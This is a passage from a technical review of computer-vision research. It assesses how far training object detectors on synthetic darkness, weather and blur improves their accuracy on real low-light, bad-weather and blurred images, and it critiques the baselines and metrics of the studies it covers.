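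### Scores that match no standard metric

The COCO scores are far higher than those the detectors' developers published. The published figures for YOLOv4-tiny come from *Scaled-YOLOv4* (Wang, Bochkovskiy and Liao, 2020).

| Detector | mAP in the 2023 study | Published COCO AP | Published AP50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, ResNet-101 | 73.56 | 43.5 | 63.8 |
| DETR, ResNet-50 | 62.37 | 42.0 | 62.4 |
| YOLOv4 | 71.49 | 43.5 | 65.7 |
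| YOLOv4-tiny | 64.52 | 22.0 | 42.0 |

None of the scores in the study can be COCO AP. The score for DETR with ResNet-50 matches its published AP50 almost exactly, but the other three detectors score 6 to 23 points above their published AP50. YOLOv4-tiny also beats DETR with ResNet-50 in the study, although its published AP50 is 20 points lower. Premakumara and colleagues do not define their mAP, and they may have used a subset of the images or classes, or their own evaluation code.

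If they used the same metric throughout, the scores before and after retraining are comparable, but the size of a gain can depend on the metric. If the evaluation dropped every detection with a confidence below 0.5, many correct boxes would not be counted, because darkness lowers confidence. Retraining could bring them back just by making the detector more confident. Standard AP would barely change, because it depends on how the detections rank by confidence, and that order would stay much the same.

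### Were the 0 percent models retrained?

A fair baseline would be a detector retrained for just as long on clean images, but the scores in the table's 0 percent rows look like those of the original detectors. The COCO scores of all four detectors match those from the first test, before any retraining, to two decimal places. Further training on clean images would almost certainly have changed at least one of them slightly. Premakumara and colleagues do seem to have trained models on clean images, since they show training curves for 0 percent.

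If so, the 70 percent models differ from the baseline in both the darkened images and the additional training. The COCO scores suggest that the additional training mattered, since they rose by 4.4 and 5.2 points for the DETR models, 1.0 for YOLOv4 and 5.0 for YOLOv4-tiny, even though most of the training images were dark. For comparison, Carion and colleagues gained 1.5 points of COCO AP by training DETR for 500 passes through the data instead of 300.

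The amount of training may also have increased with the share of darkened images. Premakumara and colleagues write that they "added" synthetic darkness to a subset of the COCO training images, which could mean darkening existing images or adding darkened copies. COCO's 2017 training set has about 118,000 images. If darkened copies were added until they made up 70 percent of the set, it would grow to about 393,000 images. With the same number of passes, the detector would then process 3.3 times as many images as it would with the clean set.

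A general improvement in the detectors is unlikely to explain all of the gains on ExDark. YOLOv4 gained 13 points on ExDark and only 1 on COCO. DETR with ResNet-101 is a less clear case. It gained 24.6 points on ExDark and 4.4 on COCO, but a better detector can improve more in hard conditions than in easy ones. In the COCO-O tests, for example, a deeper backbone added 2.0 points to Faster R-CNN's clean score and 5.2 to its bad-weather score. At that rate, a gain of 4.4 points on COCO would correspond to about 11 on ExDark, a little under half of the observed gain.

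Even the remainder is suspiciously large. In the first test, artificial darkening lowered the detectors' scores by 3 to 5 points, so retraining that removed this effect entirely would raise scores on darkened COCO images by at most that much. Yet the gains on real dark photographs were four to seven times as large. The retraining may have used much darker images than the first test, or it may have improved something broader, such as the detectors' ability to find objects with little contrast.

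Loh and Chan's work gives some independent support to the second possibility. They found that older methods for proposing object boxes failed on ExDark partly because of noise and partly because dark objects blended into the background. Removing the noise with a standard filter raised the best method's detection rate only from 53.0 to 54.9 percent, and two of the other three methods got worse. If weak contrast is a large part of the problem, dark training images without added noise could be more useful than they look.

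### Comparison with real dark training images

Loh and Chan ran a similar experiment with real dark photographs. They trained a ResNet-50 classifier on mixtures of COCO and ExDark images, keeping the total number fixed, and tested it on other images from both datasets. Their mixtures included the four proportions used in the 2023 study.

| Real dark images in training (%) | Accuracy on COCO (%) | Accuracy on ExDark (%) |
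|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.8 | 43.2 |
| 20 | 62.2 | 52.8 |
| 50 | 61.2 | 58.5 |
| 70 | 58.0 | 59.5 |

The classifier gained 16 points on dark images but lost nearly 5 on COCO, because dark photographs had replaced bright ones. Most of the improvement came early, as it did for YOLOv4. Loh and Chan also doubled the number of training images while keeping an even split. Accuracy rose by 2.1 points on COCO and 5.3 on ExDark, so a larger training set can improve accuracy on dark images even if their share stays the same.

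In the 2023 study, three of the four detectors gained more from synthetic darkness than this classifier did from real darkness, and none of the four scored lower on COCO. The sizes of the gains are not directly comparable, because classification accuracy and mAP are different measures. The COCO scores may have held up partly because the retrained detectors had more training than the baseline, if that was the case. A darkened copy of a COCO image also still shows a COCO scene, so training on it would reduce COCO scores less than training on ExDark photographs.

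The final score of DETR with ResNet-101, 76.47, is about what a detector can reach by training on ExDark itself. *GLARE* (2024), which presents a method for brightening dark images, reports an mAP of 76.32 for YOLOv3 trained on the original ExDark photographs. Sun and colleagues measured only 71.0 for YOLOv3 after similar training, so differences in procedure can shift an ExDark score by about 5 points even for the same detector. The similar scores are therefore only weak evidence that artificially darkened images are as good for training as real ones.

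### What a small gap means

After retraining, DETR with ResNet-50 scored 67.58 on COCO and 66.89 on ExDark. This small gap is not a reliable measure of how much darkness still affected the detector, because the two datasets are not equally difficult. Loh and Chan observe that many COCO objects are tiny, partly hidden or cut off, whereas ExDark images mostly show whole objects. ExDark also has only 12 classes, compared with 80 in COCO. The detector might well score higher on the ExDark scenes than on COCO if they were well lit, so even equal scores could hide a considerable loss from darkness.

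The ExDark images taken from COCO could also raise the scores. Loh and Chan counted about 312 low-light images in COCO's original training and validation sets. Even if all of them are in ExDark, they make up only 4 percent of it. The original detectors had probably trained on many of these images too, so the overlap inflates the scores both before and after retraining and can't account for much of the gain.

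Each score comes from a single run, so the amount of chance variation is unknown. The COCO results suggest it may be a few points. As the share of darkened training images increased, DETR with ResNet-50 rose from 62.4 to 64.8, fell to 63.5 and then rose to 67.6, with no obvious reason for the dip. Variation of that size could account for YOLOv4's last two changes on ExDark, each about 1 point, but not for a gain of 13 points or more in all four detectors.

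### Limitations and the follow-up paper

Premakumara and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one real dataset and four pretrained detectors, and that they retrained mainly with brightness changes. They add that other augmentation methods and settings could give different results, and recommend tests with bad weather, sensor noise and partly hidden objects. They do not discuss the baseline or the lack of repeated runs.

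The study covers blur in its first part but provides no evidence that training on synthetic blur helps with real blur. The retraining used only darkened images, and ExDark is a collection of dark photographs. The study also does not show whether a detector can learn to handle overexposure, because the retraining included no brightened images.

In *Shedding Light on Darkness*, a two-page follow-up that appeared at an IEEE conference in June 2023, Premakumara, Jalaian and Suri again retrained four detectors with AugLy and tested them on COCO and ExDark. The paper concentrates on brightness and reaches the same conclusion, without a new dataset or type of perturbation. The main study also has a six-page conference version with the same abstract, *Improving Object Detection Robustness against Natural Perturbations through Synthetic Data Augmentation* (2023). The three papers should therefore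 count as one line of evidence rather than three independent confirmations.

### How strong the evidence is, and how to settle it

The study is reasonable evidence that detectors retrained on a mixture of normal and darkened images do better in real low light than the original detectors, since all four improved at every step. It is weaker evidence that the darkening caused the improvement, because the baseline probably had less training. The gap reductions of 55 to 95 percent are too uncertain to use as estimates of the effect of darkening. Michaelis and colleagues found a much smaller gain on real night images with a different kind of augmentation, which is another reason not to expect gains of 13 to 25 points elsewhere.

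A better experiment would start each run from the same pretrained detector and use the same number of training steps, so that only the images differ:

| Training images | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Clean only | measures the effect of additional training |
| 20, 50, 70 and 90 percent darkened | shows the effect of darkening and the best share |
| 70 percent with shifted colours | shows whether any alteration would help as much |
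| 70 percent darkened, with sensor noise | shows whether more realistic darkness helps more |
| Real dark photographs from part of ExDark | shows how much real examples would achieve |

The run on clean images is the most important. If it raised the ExDark score of DETR with ResNet-101 from 51.85 to 60, the darkening would account for about 16 points of the 25-point gain. If it left the score at 52, nearly the whole gain would be due to the darkening.

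The run with noise is worthwhile because the type of noise can make a large difference. *Towards a General-Purpose Zero-Shot Synthetic Low-Light Image and Video Pipeline* (2025) describes an experiment that trained the smallest YOLOv11 model on darkened COCO images, with 100 passes for each noise model. On real, very noisy frames, the detector scored 18.5 COCO AP after training with plain Gaussian noise, 25.2 with a mixture of shot and readout noise, and 29.9 with noise estimated from real dark frames. The test used only 16 scenes, and the boxes treated as correct came from running a detector on cleaner images of the same scenes. The comparison also lacks a score for a model trained on clean images, so it shows which noise worked best but not how much the darkening helped.

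Each run should be repeated at least three times with different random seeds. That makes at least 24 training runs per detector, which would take a lot of computation for DETR. Carion and colleagues needed three days on 16 graphics cards to train it from the beginning for 300 passes over the training data. Retraining can be shorter, and starting with YOLOv4-tiny would take less computation.

All the models should then be run on the same tests and scored with COCO's standard software, with both COCO AP and AP50 reported. The ExDark test should exclude images taken from COCO or used for training, and the COCO score should cover only the 12 classes the datasets share. Separate scores for ExDark's ten types of lighting would also be useful, because uniform darkening should help most in evenly dim scenes and least where street lamps or headlights are visible. An equal gain in every type would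 suggest that something other than the darkening was responsible.

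## Other experiments that train on synthetic changes and test on real darkness and weather

Several other groups have trained detectors on altered images and tested them on real darkness or bad weather. Most found much smaller gains than the 13 to 25 points Premakumara and colleagues measured. The results depend on whether training included any real images of the difficult conditions, because a detector already trained on thousands of real dark photographs has less to learn from simulated ones.

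### Daytime images restyled as paintings

Michaelis and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on BDD100K driving images in three ways: on the originals, on copies restyled as paintings, and on both. For the weather test, they trained on images tagged "clear" and tested on clear, rainy and snowy ones. For the darkness test, they trained on daytime images and tested on day and night. The table gives COCO AP.

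| Training images | Clear | Rainy | Snowy | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 27.8 | 27.6 | 23.6 | 30.0 | 21.5 |
| Painted copies | 20.9 | 21.0 | 18.7 | 24.0 | 16.8 |
| Both | 27.7 | 28.0 | 24.2 | 30.0 | 22.5 |

Adding the painted copies raised the night score by 1.0 points and left the day score at 30.0. The gap between day and night shrank from 8.5 to 7.5 points, or 12 percent. In snow the gap shrank by 17 percent, but it was small to begin with, and the score rose by only 0.6 points. The original detector scored just 0.2 points lower on rainy images than on clear ones, so there was almost no gap to close. Michaelis and colleagues point out that many images tagged "rainy" show wet roads but no falling rain, so these results don't apply to a downpour.

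The combined set has twice as many images as the original, so the detector may have trained for longer. Longer training probably doesn't explain the night gain, because it would likely have raised the day score too. Chance is harder to rule out, because two runs of the same experiment could easily differ by 1 point.

The detector trained only on painted copies reduced the gap between day and night scores more, by 15 percent, but it scored the worst of the three at night. Its score fell 6.0 points by day and 4.7 at night, so the gap narrowed only because the day score fell further.

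Painted copies helped much more on Foggy Cityscapes, where the fog is synthetic, than on real night images. In the thickest fog, they raised the score from 18.7 to 26.2 while the clean score barely changed (36.4 to 36.3), cutting the gap between clean and foggy scores by 43 percent. The lightest fog is a fairer comparison with night, because the original detector lost 6.2 points there, not far from the 8.5 it lost in the dark. Even in that fog, painted copies cut the gap by 34 percent, nearly three times the figure for real night images. The comparison is still rough, because fog and darkness are different problems and the two datasets show different streets.

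### Restyling and random augmentation on COCO-O

Mao and colleagues tested the same kind of training on COCO-O. A Faster R-CNN trained with restyled images scored 20.4, compared with 16.4 for the standard version, and its effective robustness rose from −0.41 to +4.12. Its COCO score fell from 37.4 to 36.1, a loss of 1.3 points, although the paper's text gives the loss as 0.7. The gap between the COCO and COCO-O scores shrank by 25 percent.

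Most of COCO-O has nothing to do with visibility, however, and a detector trained on images that look like paintings has an obvious advantage on real paintings. Mao and colleagues report separate weather scores for many detectors, but for this one their paper and its supplement give only the average over all six domains. The weather images could therefore account for any part of the 4.0-point average gain, or none of it.

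They also tested two detectors trained on adversarial images, which software has changed slightly to make a detector fail. One method, Det-AdvProp, raised the score of the EfficientDet-D1 detector from 22.0 to 22.9 on COCO-O's unusual photographs and from 40.2 to 40.8 on COCO's ordinary ones. RobustDet, a method for resisting deliberate attacks, lowered the score of SSD, an older detector, from 18.7 to 13.7 on COCO-O and from 42.0 to 31.0 on COCO.

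Mao and colleagues also tested YOLOX-S, a small YOLO detector that trains with several random augmentations, by retraining it without each one in turn. Its COCO-O score fell from 19.8 to 17.7 without mixup, which overlays two images, but by only 0.3 without colour jitter, which randomly changes an image's colours and brightness.

Colour jitter is the augmentation closest to artificial darkening, so its small effect is a little discouraging. But COCO-O is a poor test of whether it helps in low light, because the dataset has few dark photographs and many sketches. The experiment also measures only what colour jitter adds on top of all the other augmentations, some of which may have similar effects.

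### Aircraft detectors on real flights

The broadest test across detectors comes from aviation. In *Common Corruptions for Evaluating and Enhancing Robustness in Air-to-Air Visual Object Detection*, Arsenos, Karampinis and colleagues (2024) studied detectors that help a drone find other aircraft. They took eight detectors trained on Airborne Object Tracking (AOT), a large dataset of in-flight images, and fine-tuned each one on AOT images with seven synthetic perturbations: rain, fog, low light, sensor noise, a reduced number of colours, and two kinds of defocus. The low-light perturbation lowers the pixel values and adds noise.

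The real test uses 10,641 images collected by flying two drones with different cameras. Some were taken in cloud, light rain or strong light. The scores are AP50 for a single class that includes aeroplanes, helicopters and small drones.

| Detector | AOT, before → after | Real flights, before → after | Gain | Gap reduction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 64.6 → 65.6 | 37.3 → 48.6 | 11.3 | 38 |
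| DETR | 58.7 → 58.1 | 33.4 → 39.1 | 5.7 | 25 |
| YOLOv8 | 56.4 → 56.1 | 24.8 → 30.4 | 5.6 | 19 |
| YOLOX | 69.3 → 66.4 | 32.7 → 37.9 | 5.2 | 22 |
| Faster R-CNN | 52.9 → 51.2 | 29.0 → 32.9 | 3.9 | 23 |
| CenterNet2 | 66.2 → 64.3 | 38.9 → 42.3 | 3.4 | 19 |
| RetinaNet | 35.7 → 36.1 | 14.2 → 16.7 | 2.5 | 10 |
| DiffusionDet | 63.8 → 62.4 | 28.5 → 29.3 | 0.8 | 6 |

All eight detectors improved on the real flights, by an average of 4.8 points, and the gap shrank by an average of 20 percent. Arsenos and colleagues highlight YOLOv5, but its gain of 11.3 points was atypical, about twice the next largest. The study did not compare these detectors with ones fine-tuned for as long on unaltered images. However, longer training is unlikely to explain the gains, because six of the eight detectors scored slightly lower on AOT after fine-tuning.

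It is less clear what the detectors became better at, because the real flights differ from AOT in cameras, surroundings and aircraft motion as well as in weather and light. Training on noise and defocus may have helped more with the unfamiliar cameras than with the weather. Arsenos and colleagues don't give separate scores for cloud, rain or strong light, or test the seven perturbations one at a time. In two example scenes they show, the original YOLOv5 raised a false alarm in strong light and missed an aircraft in light rain, while the fine-tuned version made neither mistake.

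The test set is also less varied than its size suggests. Arsenos and colleagues processed the video at 5 images per second, so the 10,641 images cover about 35 minutes of flying. Neighbouring images are nearly identical, and a few unusual flights could strongly affect the scores.

### Synthetic runways by day and night

*Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection* (2025) compares a detector trained on real daytime images of runways with several trained partly or wholly on synthetic images. All of them were pretrained on COCO. On real night images, the detectors with synthetic training did far better than the one without it, though they scored about 14 percent lower than by day. In one example, the detector trained only on real images missed the runway, while all the others found it.

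The synthetic images that produced this improvement showed daytime scenes. Adding synthetic night images made the detector trained only on synthetic data worse, and left those trained on a mixture about the same on average. The benefit must therefore have come from something other than simulated darkness, perhaps a wider range of runways or angles of approach in the synthetic images. An improvement at night after synthetic training is not, by itself, evidence that the synthetic data imitated night well.

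### Simulated darkness combined with real dark images

Researchers often test the more physically based darkening methods on detectors that are also trained on real dark photographs. Sun and colleagues compare several such methods on ExDark and on DARK FACE, a dataset of night photographs with boxes around faces. Every detector in the table was trained on annotated dark images from the dataset it was tested on. The first row shows the scores without any extra method, and the next three show methods that add simulated darkness or other synthetic data. WARLearn, which Agarwal, Birman and Hadar published in 2025, uses synthetic images without annotations. The last row shows Sun and colleagues' colour-channel module, which needs no synthetic images.

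| Method | ExDark, YOLOv3 | ExDark, TOOD | DARK FACE, YOLOv3 | DARK FACE, TOOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real dark images only | 71.0 | 72.5 | 54.8 | 57.0 |
| Darkening by Cui and colleagues | 72.5 | 74.3 | 55.7 | 59.6 |
| DAI-Net | 73.4 | – | 56.9 | – |
| WARLearn | 72.4 | 73.4 | 56.2 | 59.4 |
| Colour-channel module | 74.9 | 75.4 | 57.7 | 65.1 |

The three synthetic methods raised mAP by 0.9 to 2.6 points. These gains are small, but they come on top of training with real dark images, so simulated darkness seems to help even when real examples are available. Gap reduction can't be calculated because neither dataset has a daytime counterpart.

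The module without synthetic images did better in every column. Its largest advantage was on DARK FACE with TOOD, where it gained 8.1 points. Changing the detector may therefore help more than simulating additional darkness when annotated dark photographs are already available. The module's own developers made the comparison and took some of the other scores from an earlier paper, so differences of a few tenths of a point between methods mean little.

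Du and colleagues trained a face detector directly on darkened images and found that simulated darkness is less dependable without real dark images.

### Generated night images

In *Mitigating Illumination-Induced Domain Shift in Night-Time Pedestrian Detection for Intelligent Vehicles*, George, Khalid and colleagues (2026) converted annotated daytime street scenes to night scenes. They adapted SDXL-Turbo, a fast image generator, to night photographs from EuroCity Persons, a dataset of pedestrians in European cities.

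The main difficulty is keeping the pedestrians inside their original bounding boxes when a day image is turned into a night image. During training, a pedestrian detector checked each generated image, and the generator was penalized if the detector could no longer find the people in those boxes. A second penalty applied when a small region of the night image no longer matched the content of the same region in the day image.

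George and colleagues converted 4,266 daytime images and used them to fine-tune two detectors that had been trained only on daytime scenes: a two-stage detector from the Pedestron collection and YOLO26x. They tested both on real night photographs from EuroCity Persons. The score is the log-average miss rate (lower is better), which is the percentage of pedestrians a detector misses, averaged over nine settings that allow between 0.01 and 1 false alarms per image.

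| Images used for fine-tuning | Pedestron | YOLO26x |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 19 |
| Generated by the new method | 16 | 18 |
| Generated by CycleGAN-Turbo | 21 | 21 |
| Generated by InstructPix2Pix | 37 | 29 |
| New method, plus about 213 real night images | 15 | 17 |
| New method, plus about 853 real night images | 14 | – |
| 4,000 real night images | 14 | 16 |

The new method lowered Pedestron's miss rate by 4 points and YOLO26x's by 1. Before fine-tuning, Pedestron had a miss rate of 14 on daytime images and YOLO26x had 15. George and colleagues don't report daytime scores after fine-tuning, so we don't know how much the gap with daytime performance narrowed.

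Images from the other two generators made both detectors worse. InstructPix2Pix shrinks each picture from 1920 by 1024 pixels to 576 by 320, which leaves less than a tenth of the pixels and would make distant pedestrians harder to detect even if the night looked convincing. CycleGAN-Turbo tends to make pictures so dark that pedestrians disappear. George and colleagues adapted their own generator to the dataset but used the other two with default settings. The comparison therefore shows how harmful poor night images can be, but exaggerates the new method's advantage over well-tuned alternatives.

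On a standard measure of visual similarity, CycleGAN-Turbo's images were much closer to real night photographs than InstructPix2Pix's were, but the CycleGAN-Turbo images didn't improve either detector. A second measure compares images by the features that a YOLOv8 detector extracts from them. By that measure, these images were slightly farther from real night images (37.4) than ordinary daytime photographs were (34.8). The new method's images were 11.3 from real night images, and two separate sets of real night images were 5.6 apart.

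The 4,266 converted scenes came from the daytime dataset's validation set, which was not in YOLO26x's training data. Fine-tuning therefore gave that detector new annotated scenes as well as darkness. The new scenes alone can't be enough to improve it, since fine-tuning on other generators' conversions of the same scenes made the detectors worse. Fine-tuning on the unconverted images would show how much the new scenes contribute.

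The result for YOLO26x is fragile. The main scores are rounded to whole numbers, so a 1-point improvement could be anything from almost nothing to nearly 2 points. When George and colleagues trained the generator without the pedestrian check, the miss rate rose to 19.8, worse than with no fine-tuning. It rose to 21.9 when they removed a different safeguard that discourages the generator from changing night images.

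### Comparison with real night images

For anyone building a night-time detector, the main alternative to simulation is to collect and annotate real night photographs. Ramamonjison, Banitalebi-Dehkordi and colleagues (2021), in *SimROD*, define a measure that compares a method with this alternative:

$$\rho = 100 \times \frac{\text{AP after} - \text{AP before}}{\text{AP with real annotated images} - \text{AP before}}$$

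A $\rho$ of 100 percent means that the method worked as well as training on annotated images from the target conditions. All three scores come from the same test images, so $\rho$, unlike gap reduction, does not depend on whether the daytime scenes happen to be easier. $\rho$ also works for miss rates, because both differences change sign.

In the EuroCity experiment, training with real night images lowered Pedestron's miss rate from 20 to 14, and training with generated ones lowered it to 16. The generated images therefore gave 4 of the 6 points of improvement, a $\rho$ of 67 percent. For YOLO26x, they gave 1 of 3 points, or 33 percent. Images from CycleGAN-Turbo and InstructPix2Pix had a negative $\rho$ for both detectors.

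Mixing generated and real images worked best. With 4,266 generated images and about 853 real ones, Pedestron matched the version fine-tuned on all 4,000 real night images, so almost four fifths of the night-time annotation would be unnecessary. With only about 213 real images in the mixture, YOLO26x came within 1 point of its result from fine-tuning on real images alone, but adding more real images hardly helped.

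These figures don't show how much the generated images contributed to the mixture, because George and colleagues report no run with the 853 real images alone, but there is some indirect evidence from two mixtures. Pedestron's miss rate was 16 when they combined 853 real images with pictures from CycleGAN-Turbo and 19 when they used pictures from InstructPix2Pix, so the quality of the generated images still mattered. The real images mattered too, since adding 853 of them to the InstructPix2Pix images lowered the miss rate from 37 to 19.

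A new project would also save less work than it might seem. The team would still have to collect real night photographs for the generator, and the detector that checks the pedestrians needs some annotated images. The team would save mainly on drawing bounding boxes.

Unannotated night photographs can also help without any simulation. Ramamonjison and colleagues use a large detector to draw provisional boxes on images from the new conditions, then train on pictures that combine crops from these images and from ordinary annotated ones. Their tests cover changes of camera, artworks and synthetic perturbations, but not real night scenes.

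When annotated dark photographs are available, researchers can also brighten them instead of darkening bright ones, as Xu and colleagues did with ExDark. Their detector scored 23 points higher than the best older enhancement method on cats but only about 4 points higher on people, so its average gain overstates the benefit for finding pedestrians.

None of the BDD100K results can be compared in this way with training on real night images. The dataset has enough night images to train on, but Michaelis and colleagues wanted to test conditions that were absent from training. Without a detector trained on the night images, we cannot tell how much of the 8.5-point gap any training could have closed.

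### The gains side by side

The table lists the main results. "Real images in training" refers to real images of the difficult conditions. The scores in the last four rows are miss rates, so lower is better.

| Training change | Real test | Real images in training | Clean score | Real score | Gap reduction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painted copies | BDD100K, night | none | 30.0 → 30.0 | 21.5 → 22.5 | 12 |
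| Painted copies | BDD100K, snow | none | 27.8 → 27.7 | 23.6 → 24.2 | 17 |
| Painted copies | BDD100K, rain | none | 27.8 → 27.7 | 27.6 → 28.0 | almost no gap |
| Painted copies | COCO-O, all domains | none | 37.4 → 36.1 | 16.4 → 20.4 | 25 |
| Seven perturbations, YOLOv5 | real flights | none | 64.6 → 65.6 | 37.3 → 48.6 | 38 |
| Seven perturbations, DiffusionDet | real flights | none | 63.8 → 62.4 | 28.5 → 29.3 | 6 |
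| Darkening by Cui and colleagues, YOLOv3 | ExDark | annotated | – | 71.0 → 72.5 | – |
| DAI-Net, YOLOv3 | ExDark | annotated | – | 71.0 → 73.4 | – |
| DAI-Net, YOLOv3 | DARK FACE | annotated | – | 54.8 → 56.9 | – |
| WARLearn, TOOD | DARK FACE | annotated | – | 57.0 → 59.4 | – |
| Generated night, Pedestron | EuroCity, night | for the generator | – | 20 → 16 | – |
| Generated night, YOLO26x | EuroCity, night | for the generator | – | 19 → 18 | – |
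| Generated night and 213 real images, YOLO26x | EuroCity, night | annotated | – | 19 → 17 | – |
| Generated night and 853 real images, Pedestron | EuroCity, night | annotated | – | 20 → 14 | – |

The gap reductions range from 6 to 38 percent, well below the 55 to 95 percent that Premakumara and colleagues' best results imply. Only the first row compares day with night for a detector never trained on real night images, where the reduction is 12 percent.

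### Why the gains differ so much

Realism alone can't explain the differences. The crudest method, multiplying pixel values by a constant, produced by far the largest gains on ExDark, while physically detailed darkening added 1 or 2 points. Different baselines are a more likely explanation than crude darkening being ten times as effective. The detectors in the comparison by Sun and colleagues had already trained on real dark photographs, whereas those in the 2023 experiment started with almost none, and their baseline had probably also received less training.

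How closely the training images resemble the test conditions also matters. Ramamonjison and colleagues cite work on image classifiers in which an augmentation helped most when it looked similar to the perturbation in the test. They also cite a large study in which augmentations designed for synthetic perturbations often failed to help with natural changes, and only more varied training data reliably did. Hofmeijer and colleagues note that augmentation widens the range of images a detector learns from, but a new condition can still fall outside that range. Painted copies contain no headlamps, dark corners or sensor noise, so a gain of only 1 point at night is not surprising. The EuroCity generator, by contrast, learned from night photographs in the same dataset as the test images.

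This kind of close match may not last when the camera changes. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *AMIEOD* that methods such as DAI-Net rely on brightness-curve and white-balance settings that vary between cameras and places. They don't test this criticism of earlier work separately, but it is plausible, because a darkening pipeline tuned to one car's camera could produce the wrong colours and noise for another.

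The gaps also have different causes. On BDD100K, the same kind of camera car filmed both day and night, though on different drives. The real flights involved new cameras and new aircraft as well as bad weather. An augmentation can close part of the gap on the real flights by making the detector less dependent on one camera, even if it doesn't help in rain.

Finally, the BDD100K scores are COCO AP, whereas the flight scores are AP50, which is more lenient. If training on altered images helps detectors find objects more than it helps them draw accurate boxes, the gain will look larger in AP50 than in COCO AP. Rerunning the BDD100K detectors and reporting both scores would show whether this explains any of the difference.

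## Training on synthetic blur and testing on real blur

Few real blurred photographs are labeled with bounding boxes, so most experiments on blur use artificial blur for both training and testing. These experiments show fairly clearly that a network can learn to handle artificial blur. Evidence about real blur comes mainly from one detection study.

### Early results with classifiers

In *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*, Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016) fine-tuned VGG-16, then a standard image classifier, on mixtures of sharp and artificially blurred photographs. Three passes through the training images restored most of the accuracy lost to blur. The table gives the percentage of test images whose correct class was among the network's five best guesses.

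| Test images | Original network | Fine-tuned on sharp and defocused images | Fine-tuned on sharp images and camera shake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 90.9 | 90.6 | 90.6 |
| Defocus, radius 8 pixels | 61.0 | 87.0 | 82.4 |
| Camera shake | 69.0 | 80.8 | 88.8 |
| Straight horizontal motion, 8 pixels | 83.3 | 80.7 | 88.5 |

Training on defocus closed 88 percent of the performance gap between sharp and heavily defocused images. It also helped with camera shake but made the network slightly worse on straight motion, probably because straight motion, unlike defocus, has a direction. Camera shake follows many paths, and training on it helped with all three kinds of blur. Training also had to include sharp images, because a network fine-tuned only on the heaviest defocus scored 16.1 percent on sharp photographs.

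*Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2021) measures this carry-over for all 15 ImageNet-C perturbations. For each pair of perturbations, the score takes the robustness a network gains on one by training on the other, divides it by the gain from training on the first directly, and averages the results for the two directions. In the table above, training on defocus gave about 60 percent of the direct-training gain on camera shake, and training on camera shake gave about 82 percent of the direct-training gain on defocus, so the overlap is about 0.71. Laugros and colleagues found substantial overlap among blurs, noises, pixelation and JPEG compression, which conflicts with the earlier finding that training on one corruption doesn't help with others. That earlier finding was the basis for the training ban in the benchmark by Michaelis and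 colleagues.

Blur seems to be harder to overcome when a network must also locate objects. In the same 2016 study, Vasiljevic and colleagues fine-tuned a segmentation network, which labels every pixel. Its score on the heaviest defocus rose from 23.1 to 43.0, still far below its 68.2 on sharp images. Training closed 46 percent of the gap, about half the share it closed for classification.

### Which box is correct?

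Motion blur can make an object's bounding box incorrect, even though its class label stays correct, because a moving object leaves a smear wider than itself. Suppose a car is 100 pixels wide and its smear is 130 pixels wide but no taller. If the annotation covers the smear and a detector outputs the sharp car's box, which lies inside it, the IoU is 100/130, or about 0.77. The detection counts as correct at an IoU threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.8. If this were the only object in the test, AP50 would be 100 and COCO AP would be 60, because the box passes six of COCO's ten thresholds.

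The same 30-pixel movement lowers IoU more for small objects. A distant pedestrian 20 pixels wide leaves a smear 50 pixels wide, and the resulting IoU of 0.40 is too low for even the loosest threshold.

Blurring software can also shift an object away from its labeled box. If the simulated movement starts at a car's original position and continues 30 pixels to the right, the center of the blurred car is 15 pixels to the right of the center of its box. Mohamed Sayed and Gabriel Brostow point out in *Improved Handling of Motion Blur in Online Object Detection* that the motion blur in COCO-C has this flaw. Misplaced boxes may therefore account for some of the accuracy that detectors appear to lose in that test.

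They corrected the boxes in two ways. Centring shifts the blur kernel so that the object's average position during the exposure matches the middle of its original box. Expansion then enlarges the box to cover everywhere the object has been:

$$\hat{b}_x = b_x - |x^-|, \qquad \hat{b}_w = b_w + |x^-| + |x^+|$$

Here $b_x$ is the box's left edge, $b_w$ is its width, and $x^-$ and $x^+$ are the farthest movements to the left and right. The same formula applies vertically. For the car, movements of 15 pixels each way give a width of 130 pixels.

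The labelling convention also affects results on real footage of table tennis. For *BlurBall*, Gossard, Radovic and colleagues (2025) labelled 64,119 video frames, and the ball is a streak in 62 percent of them. They trained ball detectors with the ball's position marked either at the front of the streak, as is usual in racket sports, or in the middle. Marking the middle gave every detector they tested a higher F1 score, which combines precision and recall, with gains ranging from 0.4 points for the best detector to 19 for one of the weakest. A prediction counted as correct only if it was within 4 pixels of the label. The front of a typical streak is about 5 pixels from its middle, so a detector that finds the middle of such a streak would be marked wrong under the usual convention.

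### The main detection study

Sayed and Brostow simulated blur from a moving camera. They generated a random camera path and used it as a blur kernel for the whole image. The three types of path were very shaky, back and forth, and mostly straight. They used five lengths of each path, from 1/25 of it to all of it, with shorter lengths imitating shorter exposures.

They started with a Faster R-CNN trained on COCO and compared several remedies:

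- **Deblurring first.** A network trained on GoPro sharpens the image before detection.
- **Squinting.** Software shrinks the image along the main direction of the blur, so that detail is more even in all directions. The software is told the true kernel, which a real camera wouldn't know.
- **General robustness.** The detector trains with AugMix, which leaves out blur, or adjusts its internal statistics to each test image.
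- **Blur augmentation.** The detector trains on 10 percent sharp and 90 percent blurred images, with or without corrected boxes.
- **Specialised networks.** One detector handles sharp images and short exposures, and three others each handle long exposures with one type of path. A small classifier chooses between them, with 93 percent accuracy.

The table gives AP50 on COCO images with synthetic blur, scored against the original boxes. The study's supplement lists identical scores for all three types of path, so these figures are probably averages and don't show which type is hardest.

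| Method | Sharp | 1/10 of path | 1/5 of path | Full path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 58.5 | 32.6 | 15.8 | 4.6 |
| Deblurring, then original detector | 55.5 | 42.1 | 30.3 | 6.3 |
| AugMix | 59.3 | 38.1 | 20.7 | 8.2 |
| Squinting | 55.7 | 51.8 | 46.2 | 31.4 |
| Blur augmentation, not centred | 55.9 | 49.2 | 40.8 | 25.7 |
| Blur augmentation, centred | 56.5 | 52.4 | 46.9 | 31.4 |
| Deblurring, then blur-augmented detector | 53.9 | 48.4 | 40.4 | 15.9 |
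| Specialised networks, centred | 58.6 | 53.8 | 47.7 | 35.9 |

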